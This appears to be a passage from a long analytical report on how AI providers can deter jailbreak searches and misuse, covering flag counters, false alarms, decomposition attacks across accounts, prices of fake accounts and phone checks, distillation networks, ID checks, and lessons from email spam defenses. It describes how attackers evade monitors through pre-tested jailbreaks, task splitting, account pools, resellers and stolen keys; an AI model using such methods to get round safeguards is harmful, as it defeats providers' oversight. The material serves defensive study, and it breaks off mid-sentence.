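A detector trained on its own verdicts can't learn about attacks it never flags. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that separates a suspected jailbreak from the question it accompanies, attaches it to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. The second system found some automated attacks of a kind missing from the training data, although it missed more jailbreaks overall. The study assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector, so the low miss rates are best cases.

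### False alarms

A low k makes attacks expensive, but it also closes the accounts of innocent customers. If a customer sends L requests and the classifier wrongly flags each with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that the customer reaches k flags is

1 − Σ C(L, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(L − j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1

where C(L, j) is the number of ways to choose j requests out of L. Pfister and colleagues used this formula to estimate how many harmless sessions their rule would close. With GPT-4, their combined defense wrongly flagged about 2% of ordinary prompts. It also flagged about 26% of a set of harmless prompts that they had written to be borderline, such as questions about ciphers and password security. Under a rule of three flags, someone who sends 20 ordinary prompts has a 0.7% chance of losing the session, and someone who sends 20 borderline prompts has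 a 92% chance.

False alarms matter more when attackers are rare. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activity while the model works. It detects 93.1% of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. Suppose, as a simplification, that a provider's monitor flags 93% of attackers' sessions and 5% of ordinary ones. The provider has a million customers who each run ten sessions a week, and 100 of them are attackers. Another 10,000 do legitimate security work that looks enough like an attack for the monitor to flag half of their sessions.

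| Group | Customers | Suspended after one flag | Suspended after five flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 989,900 | 397,000 | 63 |
| Security professionals | 10,000 | 9,990 | 6,230 |
| Attackers | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Acting on a single flag would suspend two-fifths of all customers. Waiting for five flags almost eliminates wrongful suspensions of ordinary customers, because random errors rarely affect the same person five times in ten requests. It protects the security professionals much less, because the monitor repeatedly makes the same mistake about them. Of the roughly 6,400 accounts suspended after five flags, only one in 64 belongs to an attacker.

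The provider could have its staff review those accounts before suspending anyone. At ten minutes per account, the reviews would take about 27 people working full-time. The provider could also verify security professionals in advance and apply a higher threshold to them, although attackers would then have a reason to pose as security professionals.

The table also assumes that the monitor flags attackers at a high rate. If attackers learned to keep that rate down to 30% of their sessions, the five-flag rule would suspend only about 15 of the 100 each week. Lowering the threshold to catch the rest would bring back the mistaken suspensions of ordinary customers.

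### Jailbreaks developed on another model

Debenedetti and colleagues call attacks prepared on another model perfectly stealthy, since preparing them triggers no flags, but note that these attacks succeed less often because they aren't tailored to the target.

Whether the counter still matters depends on how often an attacker's prepared prompts succeed. Suppose 30% of them work on the hosted model, every failure draws a flag, and the provider closes an account at its fifth flag. Each account then has a 1 − 0.7^5 = 83% chance of getting an answer. If only 1% of the prompts work, the chance falls to 5%, and the attacker will need about 20 accounts on average. If the hosted model resists attacks developed elsewhere, attackers have to search on the model itself, where the provider can count their failures.

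### Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

An attacker may also avoid flags by splitting a harmful task into parts that each look innocent and combining the answers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested this with 50 biology questions that strong models tended to refuse and weak models couldn't answer. A small model with no safeguards split each question, sent the parts to a stronger model, and put the answers together. With GPT-5 as the stronger model, this produced the right answer 51% of the time, compared with 1% for asking directly and 19% for the best of four jailbreaks. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers may have been guesses.

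Classifiers have trouble with such requests. Even after training on examples of the attack, a detector scored a harmful part above a harmless one only 76% of the time, compared with 89% for ordinary jailbreaks and 50% for random guessing. A counter built on this detector would either miss many of the harmful parts or flag many innocent people.

The researchers had more success with a defense that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. For one model, this raised the corresponding figure from 71% to 86%. Unlike a counter, this defense can detect when several mildly suspicious requests fit together. It also keeps old evidence that would drop out of a list of the most recent requests. But false alarms still rose considerably for every detector in the study when attackers mixed in many harmless requests.

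This kind of memory works only if the attacker keeps using the same account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, studies attacks on computer systems in which the attacker sends each part of the task from a different account. An ordinary monitor nearly always caught split tasks when all the parts were in one conversation, but caught only about 20% of them when the parts were spread across accounts.

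Their alternative groups similar requests from all customers as they arrive. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related conversations together. The system caught attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary monitor and added almost no delay for 99% of traffic. During two months of attempts to defeat it, the system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt on several accounts. The 30 accounts in the first section's cost example, each with its own short list of flags, might show up as a single group.

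However, the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, because more harmless requests resemble the suspicious ones. The simulations had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a large commercial service would have far more.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove a limit on what any such system can do. Three accounts might each ask for a different piece of ordinary code. They may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who will assemble the pieces into something harmful. If nothing links the accounts, the provider sees the same requests in both cases, so a rule that stops the attacker must also block one of the strangers.

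A defender can refuse fewer innocent requests if it recognizes returning customers. Sun and colleagues calculated the difference for an ideal defender that knows exactly what each request would provide. If every innocent customer appears under a new identity, the defender must refuse 17.5% of innocent requests for the same pieces to stop all the attacks. If innocent customers return under accounts the provider recognizes, it must refuse only 0.8%, because it can trust the familiar accounts and block the new ones. But retries remove much of this benefit. With refusals held to 1%, attackers succeeded 37% of the time when they could try each piece twice and 92% of the time when they could try it 16 times.

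Practical defenses did worse. Sun and colleagues tested eight, allowing each to refuse at most 1% of innocent requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. The best defense within those limits let 97.6% of attacks through on the first attempt. On kinds of task the defenses had not seen before, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

The defenses are weakest when the attacker asks for pieces that many innocent people also want, such as common programming functions. When the researchers included only one innocent request for each of the attacker's, two of the defenses limited the success rate of attacks on unfamiliar tasks to 40% and 65% on the first attempt, although a few retries again removed most of the benefit. A provider may therefore do better against tasks that depend on unusual knowledge.

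Sun and colleagues conclude that the provider must either link accounts reliably or make new identities and retries expensive. The ideal defender's result also suggests giving new accounts less freedom than established ones. An attacker would then have to buy established accounts, or spend time building up a history on new ones, before doing anything suspicious.

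## What a new account costs an attacker

A banned attacker has to open another account, and how much money and effort that takes depends on what the provider asks for at sign-up. An email address costs next to nothing. A provider can also require a phone number, a payment card, proof that the customer belongs to a company or school, or a government identity document, and it can limit how many accounts come from one internet address. Attackers can fake, rent or steal all of these. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts whose operators combined disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from ordinary households.

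### CAPTCHAs and phone checks

Websites have long tried to slow automated sign-ups with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easier for people than for software. Attackers responded by paying people to solve them. A 2010 study by Motoyama and colleagues found prices as low as $1 per thousand puzzles. At that price, solving one puzzle for each of 80 new accounts costs eight cents.

*Broken Gates* (2026) tested reCAPTCHA v3, a newer Google system that scores a visitor's behavior instead of setting a puzzle. Paid solving services got past it at most 63% of the time. An AI agent got past it 99% of the time when its browser was signed in to an established Google account, though a newly created account wasn't enough. The attacker needs only one such account and can reuse it for every attempt.

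Attackers can also buy finished accounts cheaply. In 2013, Kurt Thomas and colleagues reported that they had spent ten months monitoring 27 merchants who sold fraudulent Twitter accounts in bulk, typically for a few cents each. The researchers identified several million of the merchants' accounts, and Twitter disabled 95% of them. In 2014, Thomas and another team studied Google accounts that merchants sold with the phone check already passed. Prices had fallen by 30% to 40% while merchants were using free internet phone numbers, and stayed down until Google limited the supply of numbers by penalizing the carriers whose numbers merchants abused most. Banning accounts one at a time would not have limited that supply.

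The most recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what vendors charge for an SMS verification, meaning the use of their phone number to receive one sign-up code. According to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper in *Science* that introduced it, the index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 vendors, concentrated on the ten with the most traffic, and calculate the index from four of them at a time. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

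| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The university's announcement lists social networks, shops, dating apps and games, but no AI service, so these averages are only a rough guide to the price of passing phone verification on one. They also leave out failed verifications. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because platforms block many virtual numbers but can't easily tell a physical SIM card in a vendor's rack from one in a customer's phone.

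A provider that accepts numbers from every country lets the attacker buy the cheapest. It could accept only more expensive numbers, such as Japanese or Australian ones, but it would then turn away its American and British customers. Prices are higher when the buyer needs a number from a particular country. Verifications for WhatsApp, which shows users' numbers to one another, averaged $1.02, compared with $0.10 for Instagram. A model provider doesn't show customers' numbers to anyone, so attackers have little reason to pay more for a particular country's number.

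### One phone number, several accounts

These prices can still overstate what an attacker pays per account, because one phone number may verify several. Thomas's team found that 58% of the abusive Google accounts in their study were on numbers that supported five or more accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out how much this saves. Let K be the price of a number, m the most accounts it can verify, and c the cost of everything each account needs separately. If every account has its own number, g accounts cost

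g × (K + c)

If accounts share numbers, they cost

K × ⌈g/m⌉ + g × c

where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up to a whole number. With invented prices of $1 for a number and ten cents for everything else, 80 accounts cost $88 with a number each, but only $24 if each number verifies five. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues calculate that an estimate based on one number per account overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

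Limits per internet address can also raise an attacker's costs. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, limits how many of its volunteer-run servers can share an address, which makes it more expensive for one party to run a large part of the network. Tor raised the limit from two to eight in 2023. In one model, this cut the cost of one kind of attack by between 8% and 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to a server.

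Making phone numbers more expensive to use, for instance by accepting only physical SIM cards, can add more to the price of an honest customer's account than to the price of an attacker's. If it adds a dollar per number, a customer with one account pays the whole dollar, while an attacker who verifies five accounts with the same number pays 20 cents for each. Maleki and colleagues show that a low enough cap on accounts per number removes the attacker's saving without raising the price for a customer with only one account.

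A cap on accounts per phone number works only within one company. Anton Dek, who co-leads the Cambridge project, says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the cost of the card by selling verifications for popular apps, then profit by selling the same number for less popular ones. An attacker may therefore pay only a small fraction of the card's cost for an account, even if the model provider allows just one account per number.

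### The price of a ban

The hypothetical search in the previous section sent 1,000 requests for $20 and lost 80 accounts to a ban on every fifth flag. At an assumed $15 per account, the search cost $1,220 in total.

At the Cambridge index's US average, replacing a banned account costs $0.26 and each flag costs about $0.05. The 80 accounts cost $20.80 and the search costs $40.80. The account cost includes only the phone check, but $41 seems unlikely to deter anyone willing to send a thousand requests.

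Free credit can make the search even cheaper. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that resellers open Anthropic accounts in bulk to collect a $5 credit on each. In the example, an account sends only about 25 cents' worth of requests before the provider bans it, so the credit would cover all of them and the attacker would pay only the $20.80. A provider could avoid paying for searches like this one by withholding credit until it knew more about a customer.

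The cost rises quickly if an attacker has to involve real people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied a marketplace where software can post jobs for people. One advertisement, with up to 100 places, offered $12 to $15 for creating US Gmail accounts and registering them with Google Voice, a free phone service. It drew 87 applications. Another offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. Qian also mentions that iris scans for Worldcoin, a project that registers people by their eyes, sold for under $30 each on a black market.

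| What the attacker has to replace | Price | Cost of one flag | Cost of 80 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US phone check | $0.26 | $0.05 | $21 |
| US phone check that works 21% of the time | $1.24 | $0.25 | $99 |
| Gmail and Google Voice account from a hired worker | $15 | $3 | $1,200 |
| Iris scan from a recruited person | $30 | $6 | $2,400 |
| Verified financial account from a hired worker | $150 | $30 | $12,000 |

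The last three prices are for other services, and two of them are advertised prices, which may differ from what buyers paid. Still, they suggest that requiring a real person behind each account matters much more than banning accounts after five flags instead of ten. The lower flag limit doubles the cost of the accounts needed for the search, whereas moving from the first row of the table to the fourth multiplies it by more than 100.

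### Account networks that copy models

The largest known networks of fraudulent accounts on language models belong to people trying to copy the models. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, takes a great many answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so labs there reached it through proxy services, which forward customers' requests from accounts opened elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese labs. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

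The numbers kept growing. In June the company told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts, according to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The last column of this table divides the exchanges by accounts and days:

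| Campaign, as described by Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 26 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |

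Even on Alibaba's busiest day, the average account sent fewer than one request per minute, so a limit thousands of times stricter than Anthropic's 4,000 per minute would not have slowed it. Accounts may have sent requests in bursts that the averages don't show, and proxy accounts also carried other customers' requests. But the Moonshot accounts could have sent a hundred times as many requests and still looked like busy customers.

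When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Passing phone checks for 5,000 new accounts would cost about $1,300 at the average US price, a trivial sum for a company collecting 151 million exchanges.

The copiers' volume of prompts gave them away. Anthropic saw variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, along with shared payment methods and synchronized timing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini that Google recognized while it was happening, but does not give the number of accounts. In a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI told providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, to compare what customers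 pay with how much they use, and to share information with each other, because the copiers automatically switch to another route when one is blocked.

Someone who needs a jailbreak to work only once would set off few of these alarms, because a search as short as the one He and colleagues ran on GPT-5 involves too few queries to stand out. The published cases are also limited to those that companies detected, so they are weak evidence about small, careful attackers. The copying campaigns are good evidence that per-account limits can't cap an organization's total use, but they don't measure how much a ban hinders a lone attacker with no supplier of accounts.

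In an episode closer to a jailbreak search, a lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts the test used. If the requests had been spread evenly over 5,000 accounts, each would have sent two or three, and a velocity counter that closes accounts after five flags would not have closed any.

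### Using somebody else's account

A lone attacker can rent access to such a pool. Chinese developers call the proxy services "transfer stations". According to Qian, they can buy access to Claude through them for as little as 10% of the official price. Operators keep prices down by collecting free credits, splitting one $200 subscription among several people, and possibly selling records of their customers' conversations. Some accounts come from stolen payment cards. Qian, whose research relies partly on informal conversations, reports that suppliers can replace a banned operation within hours.

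When an attacker rents access from a reseller, the reseller bears the cost of replacing banned accounts. If the provider bans one after a flag, the attacker's next request goes through another. If a reseller spread the invented search evenly over 20,000 accounts, the search's 400 flags would average one for every 50 accounts. The attacker would pay only the $20 for requests, or less at the reseller's discount. The reseller might drop the attacker if it checked which customers were getting its accounts banned.

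Renting has drawbacks for the attacker. The reseller can read and keep every request, which Qian warns could lead to blackmail. It may also supply a cheaper model than advertised. In an audit of 17 such services that Qian describes, models sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% through Google's own service. An attacker could spend days finding a jailbreak for the wrong model, or get poor instructions from it.

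An attacker can also get access with a stolen API key, the secret code a customer's software sends with each request so the provider knows whom to charge. Anthropic says proxy services often use keys stolen from legitimate companies or individuals. The attacker gets the real customer's limits and good record, which undermines the case for giving established accounts more freedom than new ones. Any flags for misuse count against the victim, and banning the account cuts the victim off. Anthropic gives no prices for stolen keys. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using its customers' stolen keys to get around safeguards and produce harmful images.

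Some attackers may not need to buy or steal anything. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free chat pages and apps into programming interfaces. The projects connect to 64 AI services by 1,588 routes, and 93% of them date from 2026. About a fifth of the routes (304) can select or rotate among several accounts, which lets users combine their free allowances. Hou and colleagues also mention a project that uses the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot to write software. Any flags raised by a jailbreak attempt made that way would presumably go to the restaurant's account.

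### Identity checks

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, no other major consumer AI service had done this. Anthropic asks when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail the check.

Checking ID only after an account looks suspicious adds little to an attacker's costs. Attackers with spare accounts can abandon the suspected one, as they would a banned one, and pay 26 cents for another phone check. The ID check mainly helps innocent customers, who can keep their accounts by proving who they are. To make replacement accounts expensive, a provider has to require ID before granting access. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring an ID check for API access to some of its advanced models. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, a limit similar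 to the cap on sharing that Maleki and colleagues recommend.

Attackers can get around these checks too. Qian describes forged documents, deepfakes that pass as live faces, and agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete the check in person. The closest available price is $30 for an iris scan, but it comes from a different system. If model accounts cost the same, the hypothetical search would cost about $2,400, which is enough to discourage a curious teenager but not a well-funded group.

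People whose faces are used to pass these checks may end up worse off than the attacker. Criminals can reuse a harvested face to open fraudulent bank accounts, and the person it belongs to may suffer the legal consequences. Ordinary customers also have to trust the provider with a copy of their ID. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on European adult websites, notes that people who care about privacy may prefer email or SMS checks, but these also suit anyone producing reusable verified accounts at low cost. Only one of the 15 companies in the study offered an SMS check, and it accepted a virtual number.

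Some honest users can't pass the checks for a new account at all. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes part of the demand for unofficial access to students who can't afford business prices and to researchers in places such as China, who submit many papers to AI conferences but have no official access to leading models. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports frequent complaints on Chinese social media about Claude accounts being suspended without warning. Strict checks therefore send honest customers to resellers, where their traffic helps hide that of dishonest customers.

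### Vetted access to sensitive capabilities

A provider can limit the burden of strict checks by requiring them only for its most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public. By September 2026 it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although seven Chinese labs had targeted its public models since February. This is encouraging but weak evidence that restricting access helps, since the public models may have been good enough for the labs' purposes.

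Vetting also makes a velocity counter more useful. An approved organization that loses access can't buy a new account for 26 cents, and a provider with a few hundred such customers can investigate each flag and learn their normal usage. The headroom problem shrinks because the provider no longer has to set one threshold for millions of unknown users.

Attackers can exploit a special program by impersonating the people it serves. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often set up accounts through its routes for schools, security researchers and startups, and it has since tightened verification for all three. Stricter verification is likely to be hardest for independent researchers, who have no well-known employer to vouch for them. It also doesn't stop attackers from using a key stolen from an organization that has already been verified.

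## What the fight against email spam showed

Email providers faced a similar problem long before language models existed. Sending a message cost almost nothing, a blocked sender could return under another name, and filters made mistakes. From the 1990s on, researchers and mail administrators proposed simple limits that did not depend on a message's content, and in several cases they measured or calculated the effects.

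### Postage paid in computing time

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message, an arrangement now called proof of work. They preferred this to charging money because they thought a note to a friend shouldn't cost as much as a stamp.

The sender's computer builds the puzzle from the message, the recipient's address and the time, and sends the solution with the message. The recipient's computer checks the solution and discards the message if the solution is wrong or the time is out of date. Solving the puzzle has to take much longer than checking it, perhaps ten seconds compared with a hundredth of a second. Solving a thousand puzzles also has to take about a thousand times as long as solving one, so that sending in bulk doesn't reduce the work per message.

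One of Dwork and Naor's puzzles uses a large prime number p. Given a number x, the sender must find a y whose square leaves the remainder x when divided by p. If p is 23 and x is 13, then y = 6 works, because 6² = 36 = 23 + 13. Checking y takes one multiplication, but finding it takes at least about log₂ p multiplications by any known method, or roughly 1,000 for a prime of the length they suggest.

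If each message requires a ten-second puzzle, one computer can send at most 8,640 messages a day. Someone who writes 20 a day would hardly notice the delay, but a junk mailer with a million addresses would need 116 computers to reach them all in a day. Recipients could exempt their regular correspondents, and approved bulk mailers could pay for a shortcut that makes the puzzles easy.

Adam Back proposed a simpler version in 1997 without knowing about the earlier work, and Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, describes how it developed. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. The sender's computer takes the recipient's address and the date, adds a number, and keeps changing the number until the hash begins with k zeros. Each try has a 1 in 2^k chance, so the average number of tries is

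2^k

With k = 20, the sender needs about a million tries, and each additional zero bit doubles the work. The recipient needs only one hash to check the result. The recipient's server records accepted solutions so that nobody can use one twice.

Back recognized that an attacker could have each of many hijacked computers solve its own puzzles, as an ordinary user's computer would. This turned out to be a serious problem for using puzzles against spam.

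### How hard the puzzle has to be

The main test of the idea was a calculation in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*. Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how long each puzzle would have to take to stop spammers, and whether ordinary people could still send their mail. Their September version corrects an arithmetic mistake in the version they presented at a workshop earlier that year.

Laurie and Clayton first estimated how many legitimate emails a typical computer sent each day. In mid-2004, people sent about 72 billion emails a day, of which 65% were spam, leaving 25 billion legitimate messages. Dividing these among 260 million computers gives nearly 100 each. About 40% came from mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton exempted because a list can't solve a separate puzzle for every subscriber. That left about 60 messages per computer per day.

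Next they estimated what a spammer needed to earn. A computer, electricity and an internet connection cost at most $1 a day, and the spammer might want another $1 for labor. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per message, earning $2 a day took 40,000 messages, so a puzzle that took just over two seconds per message would have made spamming unprofitable. But advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per message and might do so again if spam became scarcer. With about one sale for every 33,000 messages, an advertiser paying that rate would spend $33 per sale, and some sellers were charging $59.95 for fake medicines that cost $2.50 to make.

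At 0.1 cents a message, the spammer needs to send only 2,000 a day to earn $2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the puzzle has to take

86,400 / 2,000 = 43.2 seconds

The limit of 2,000 is 33 times the average of 60, but spammers would buy fast computers while everyone else used what they had. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) describes puzzles whose solving time depends on memory speed, which varies less between computers than processor speed does. Even these puzzles took about four times as long on a slow television set-top box as on a fast workstation. This fourfold difference reduces the headroom from 33 times the average to about 8 times.

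Spammers could also use other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton assumed that viruses had given spammers control of a million machines, whose owners would unknowingly pay for the computing. The cost of a puzzle doesn't deter a spammer with free computing, so the puzzle has to limit the number of messages directly. Holding spam to 1% of legitimate mail means allowing 250 million spam messages a day, or 250 per hijacked machine. Each puzzle must then take 346 seconds, nearly six minutes, and the headroom is only about 4. This time the calculation doesn't adjust for speed, because the hijacked machines would be a mixture of fast and slow ones.

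To find out whom these limits would stop, they looked at one weekday's outgoing mail from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider:

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit on a spammer's machine | 2,000 messages | 250 messages |
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Headroom | 8 | 4 |
| Legitimate senders over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
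| Legitimate senders over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are much worse because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night, while many people turn on a computer, write their messages and want to send them right away. Spreading 250 messages evenly over 24 hours allows about 11 an hour, and 13% of customers sent more than that in at least one hour.

Laurie and Clayton concluded that a universal puzzle was infeasible, and would have wanted a headroom of many thousands. Several of their inputs are rough, especially the number of hijacked machines. They also left out specialized hardware, which would help spammers, and probably overestimated ordinary use per computer, which makes the headroom look smaller than it is. But no plausible correction would raise the headroom from 4 to several thousand.

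Comparing a limit with average use also overstates the room it leaves for the busiest customers. In the British data, 93.5% of senders were below the average of 60, and a limit set at four or eight times that average still stopped some honest people. A provider therefore has to compare an attacker's use with that of its busiest legitimate customers, who often depend on the service most.

### Charging suspected spammers more

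Liu and Camp (2006) replied to this calculation in *When Proof of Work Works*, which proposed requiring one of two amounts of computation per message. In their main example, a sender with a clean record computes for 10 seconds per message. New senders compute for 350 seconds per message until they have shown that they send legitimate mail, and anyone whose mail a filter marks as spam must do the same for the next 14 messages. The filter catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages. In a simulation, spammers averaged 349 seconds per message and legitimate senders averaged 52.

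The second average is easy to reproduce. A legitimate sender gets about 100 messages through at the low price between false alarms, followed by 14 at the high price:

(100 × 10 + 14 × 350) / 114 ≈ 52 seconds

About four-fifths of the burden on legitimate senders comes from the filter's mistakes. The filter doesn't have to be very accurate to burden spammers, because each detection increases the time required for the next ten messages. If each message takes 370 seconds during that penalty and 20 seconds otherwise, a spammer facing a filter that catches only 60% of spam still needs an average of 348 seconds per message.

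Liu and Camp agree that any single work requirement high enough to stop spam would hinder legitimate users. Their scheme needs a filter to read the mail and someone to track each sender's reputation, so it gives up the main attraction of the original idea, which was that nobody would have to judge messages or keep records on senders. They also found that the lower work requirement could be zero, in which case the scheme becomes a list of trusted senders, with a heavy requirement for everyone else.

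In CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* (2006), the email expert John Levine objected that spammers would find out which of their hijacked computers had good reputations and send from those. He also reported that Dwork had agreed that hijacked machines made proof of work unusable. Levine worried about a grandmother who could no longer send email because a spammer had taken over her computer. A reader replied that she still could, at six minutes a message, and Levine answered that she would call to complain.

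A spammer with a good reputation can do more damage the longer the record takes to change. If the filter catches 99% of spam and updates the record at once, a hijacked computer sends about one message before the time required per message goes up. If the update takes an hour, the computer can send 360 messages at ten seconds each. A velocity counter on a language model has the same weakness if flags reach it late.

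A simpler variation, which Gardner-Stephen suggested in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* (2007), requires an hour of computing for each message that a filter flags as suspicious and none for the rest. With a filter that is 99.9% accurate, legitimate senders would need an average of 3.6 seconds of computing per message and could send 24,000 messages a day per computer, while spammers could send about 24. Ten million hijacked computers would still deliver about 240 million spam messages a day (the paper says 24 million, which appears to be a slip).

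The ratio between 24,000 and 24 is 1,000, far better than 4 or 8, but all of the improvement comes from the filter. If the filter is 95% accurate, the ratio falls to about 20. The puzzle is still useful because it delays a wrongly suspected message instead of losing it. An administrator can therefore require a puzzle for messages that are only 5% likely to be spam, even though rejecting them all would be unacceptable.

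Gardner-Stephen expected spammers to keep rewording a message until the filter let it through without demanding payment. To stop them from using the filter's verdicts to search for a way past it, he suggested temporarily blocking any computer that repeatedly abandoned a message after the server demanded payment. This is essentially a velocity counter on flagged requests, which a model provider might use for the same reason.

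Proof of work never became a common defense against spam. Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), acknowledged that related schemes had not reduced spam worldwide and suggested that too few people had adopted them. A mail server that requires proof of work risks losing messages from everyone whose software can't produce it. The obstacle is much smaller for a model provider because it can change the rules on its own servers without waiting for the rest of the internet.

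### Greylisting

Greylisting requires only that the sender try again. When a message arrives from an unfamiliar combination of sender, internet address and recipient, the mail server returns a temporary error. If the sender tries again after a few minutes, the server accepts the message and records the combination. Ordinary mail servers retry automatically, but a lot of spam software moves on to the next recipient.

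Early results from greylisting were good. An administrator who had installed it at many sites, including the University of Alberta, reported in OpenBSD's *Effectiveness of Greylisting* that it generally cut mail sessions by 50% to 65%. Some users called to report broken mail because the spam had stopped. Several years later, when greylisting was well known, Levine reported in CircleID's *Greylisting Still Works* that about two-thirds of the unfamiliar addresses that contacted his server still never retried successfully.

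In *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*, Pagani, De Astis and colleagues tested greylisting on 11 samples of spammers' malware. The samples came from four families that had sent over 70% of the world's spam in 2014, and the researchers ran each sample against a mail server they controlled. They also tested nolisting, in which a domain lists a main mail server that doesn't work and a backup that does. Legitimate senders try the backup when the main server fails.

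| Spam program | Share of spam from hijacked computers, 2014 | Greylisting | Nolisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutwail | 47% | stopped it | failed |
| Kelihos | 36% | failed | stopped it |
| Darkmailer (two versions) | 10% | stopped both | failed |

Kelihos had evidently adapted to greylisting. It waited at least 300 seconds before retrying, the default delay in popular greylisting software, and eventually got through even when the researchers raised the delay to six hours. Cutwail got around nolisting by going straight to the backup server. Each measure was weak alone, but more than ten years after they came into use, the two together still stopped all the programs, which were responsible for most of the world's spam.

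This is fairly strong evidence that small obstacles deter mass attackers. The spammers could have copied the retry feature from any ordinary mail program. They presumably didn't bother because most mail servers accepted their messages without it, and a spammer with millions of addresses loses little by skipping the difficult ones. The experiment covers only one point in time, however, and spammers would have had more reason to adapt if every server had used both measures.

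Greylisting worked almost entirely because spam software stopped trying to deliver the mail, and the delay rarely gave defenders time to respond. Its supporters had argued that by the time a spammer retried, other people would have reported the address and it would be on a blacklist. Levine checked this against his server's logs and found that few of the addresses later appeared on a blacklist. Those that did generally took hours or days to appear, much longer than anyone would want to delay mail.

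Greylisting also disrupted legitimate mail. At a university department in Milan that used a five-minute delay, only half of the greylisted messages that eventually arrived did so within ten minutes, and some took more than 50. Pagani and colleagues couldn't tell how many of these were spam, so they also sent test messages from ten large webmail services to a server with a six-hour delay. Two services gave up within the six hours, and AOL stopped after half an hour. Five services retried from more than one internet address, which can make a familiar sender look new. Administrators usually exempt the large services to avoid these problems, as Dwork and Naor had exempted regular correspondents.

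### Limits on outgoing mail

Webmail companies also limited how many messages a customer could send. Hotmail allowed 100 a day in 2004. *Stopping Outgoing Spam* (Goodman and Rounthwaite, 2004) argues that such limits often make almost no difference to what a spammer pays per message.

Suppose an account costs C to open, each spam message has a chance p of drawing a complaint, and the company closes the account L days after the first complaint. If the daily limit D is small compared with 1/p, the account sends about

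L × D + 1/p

messages before it closes. The cost per message is C divided by that number. Goodman and Rounthwaite estimate that C is 2 cents, the labor of solving one CAPTCHA, that one message in 1,000 draws a complaint, and that L is two days. The formula then gives these costs:

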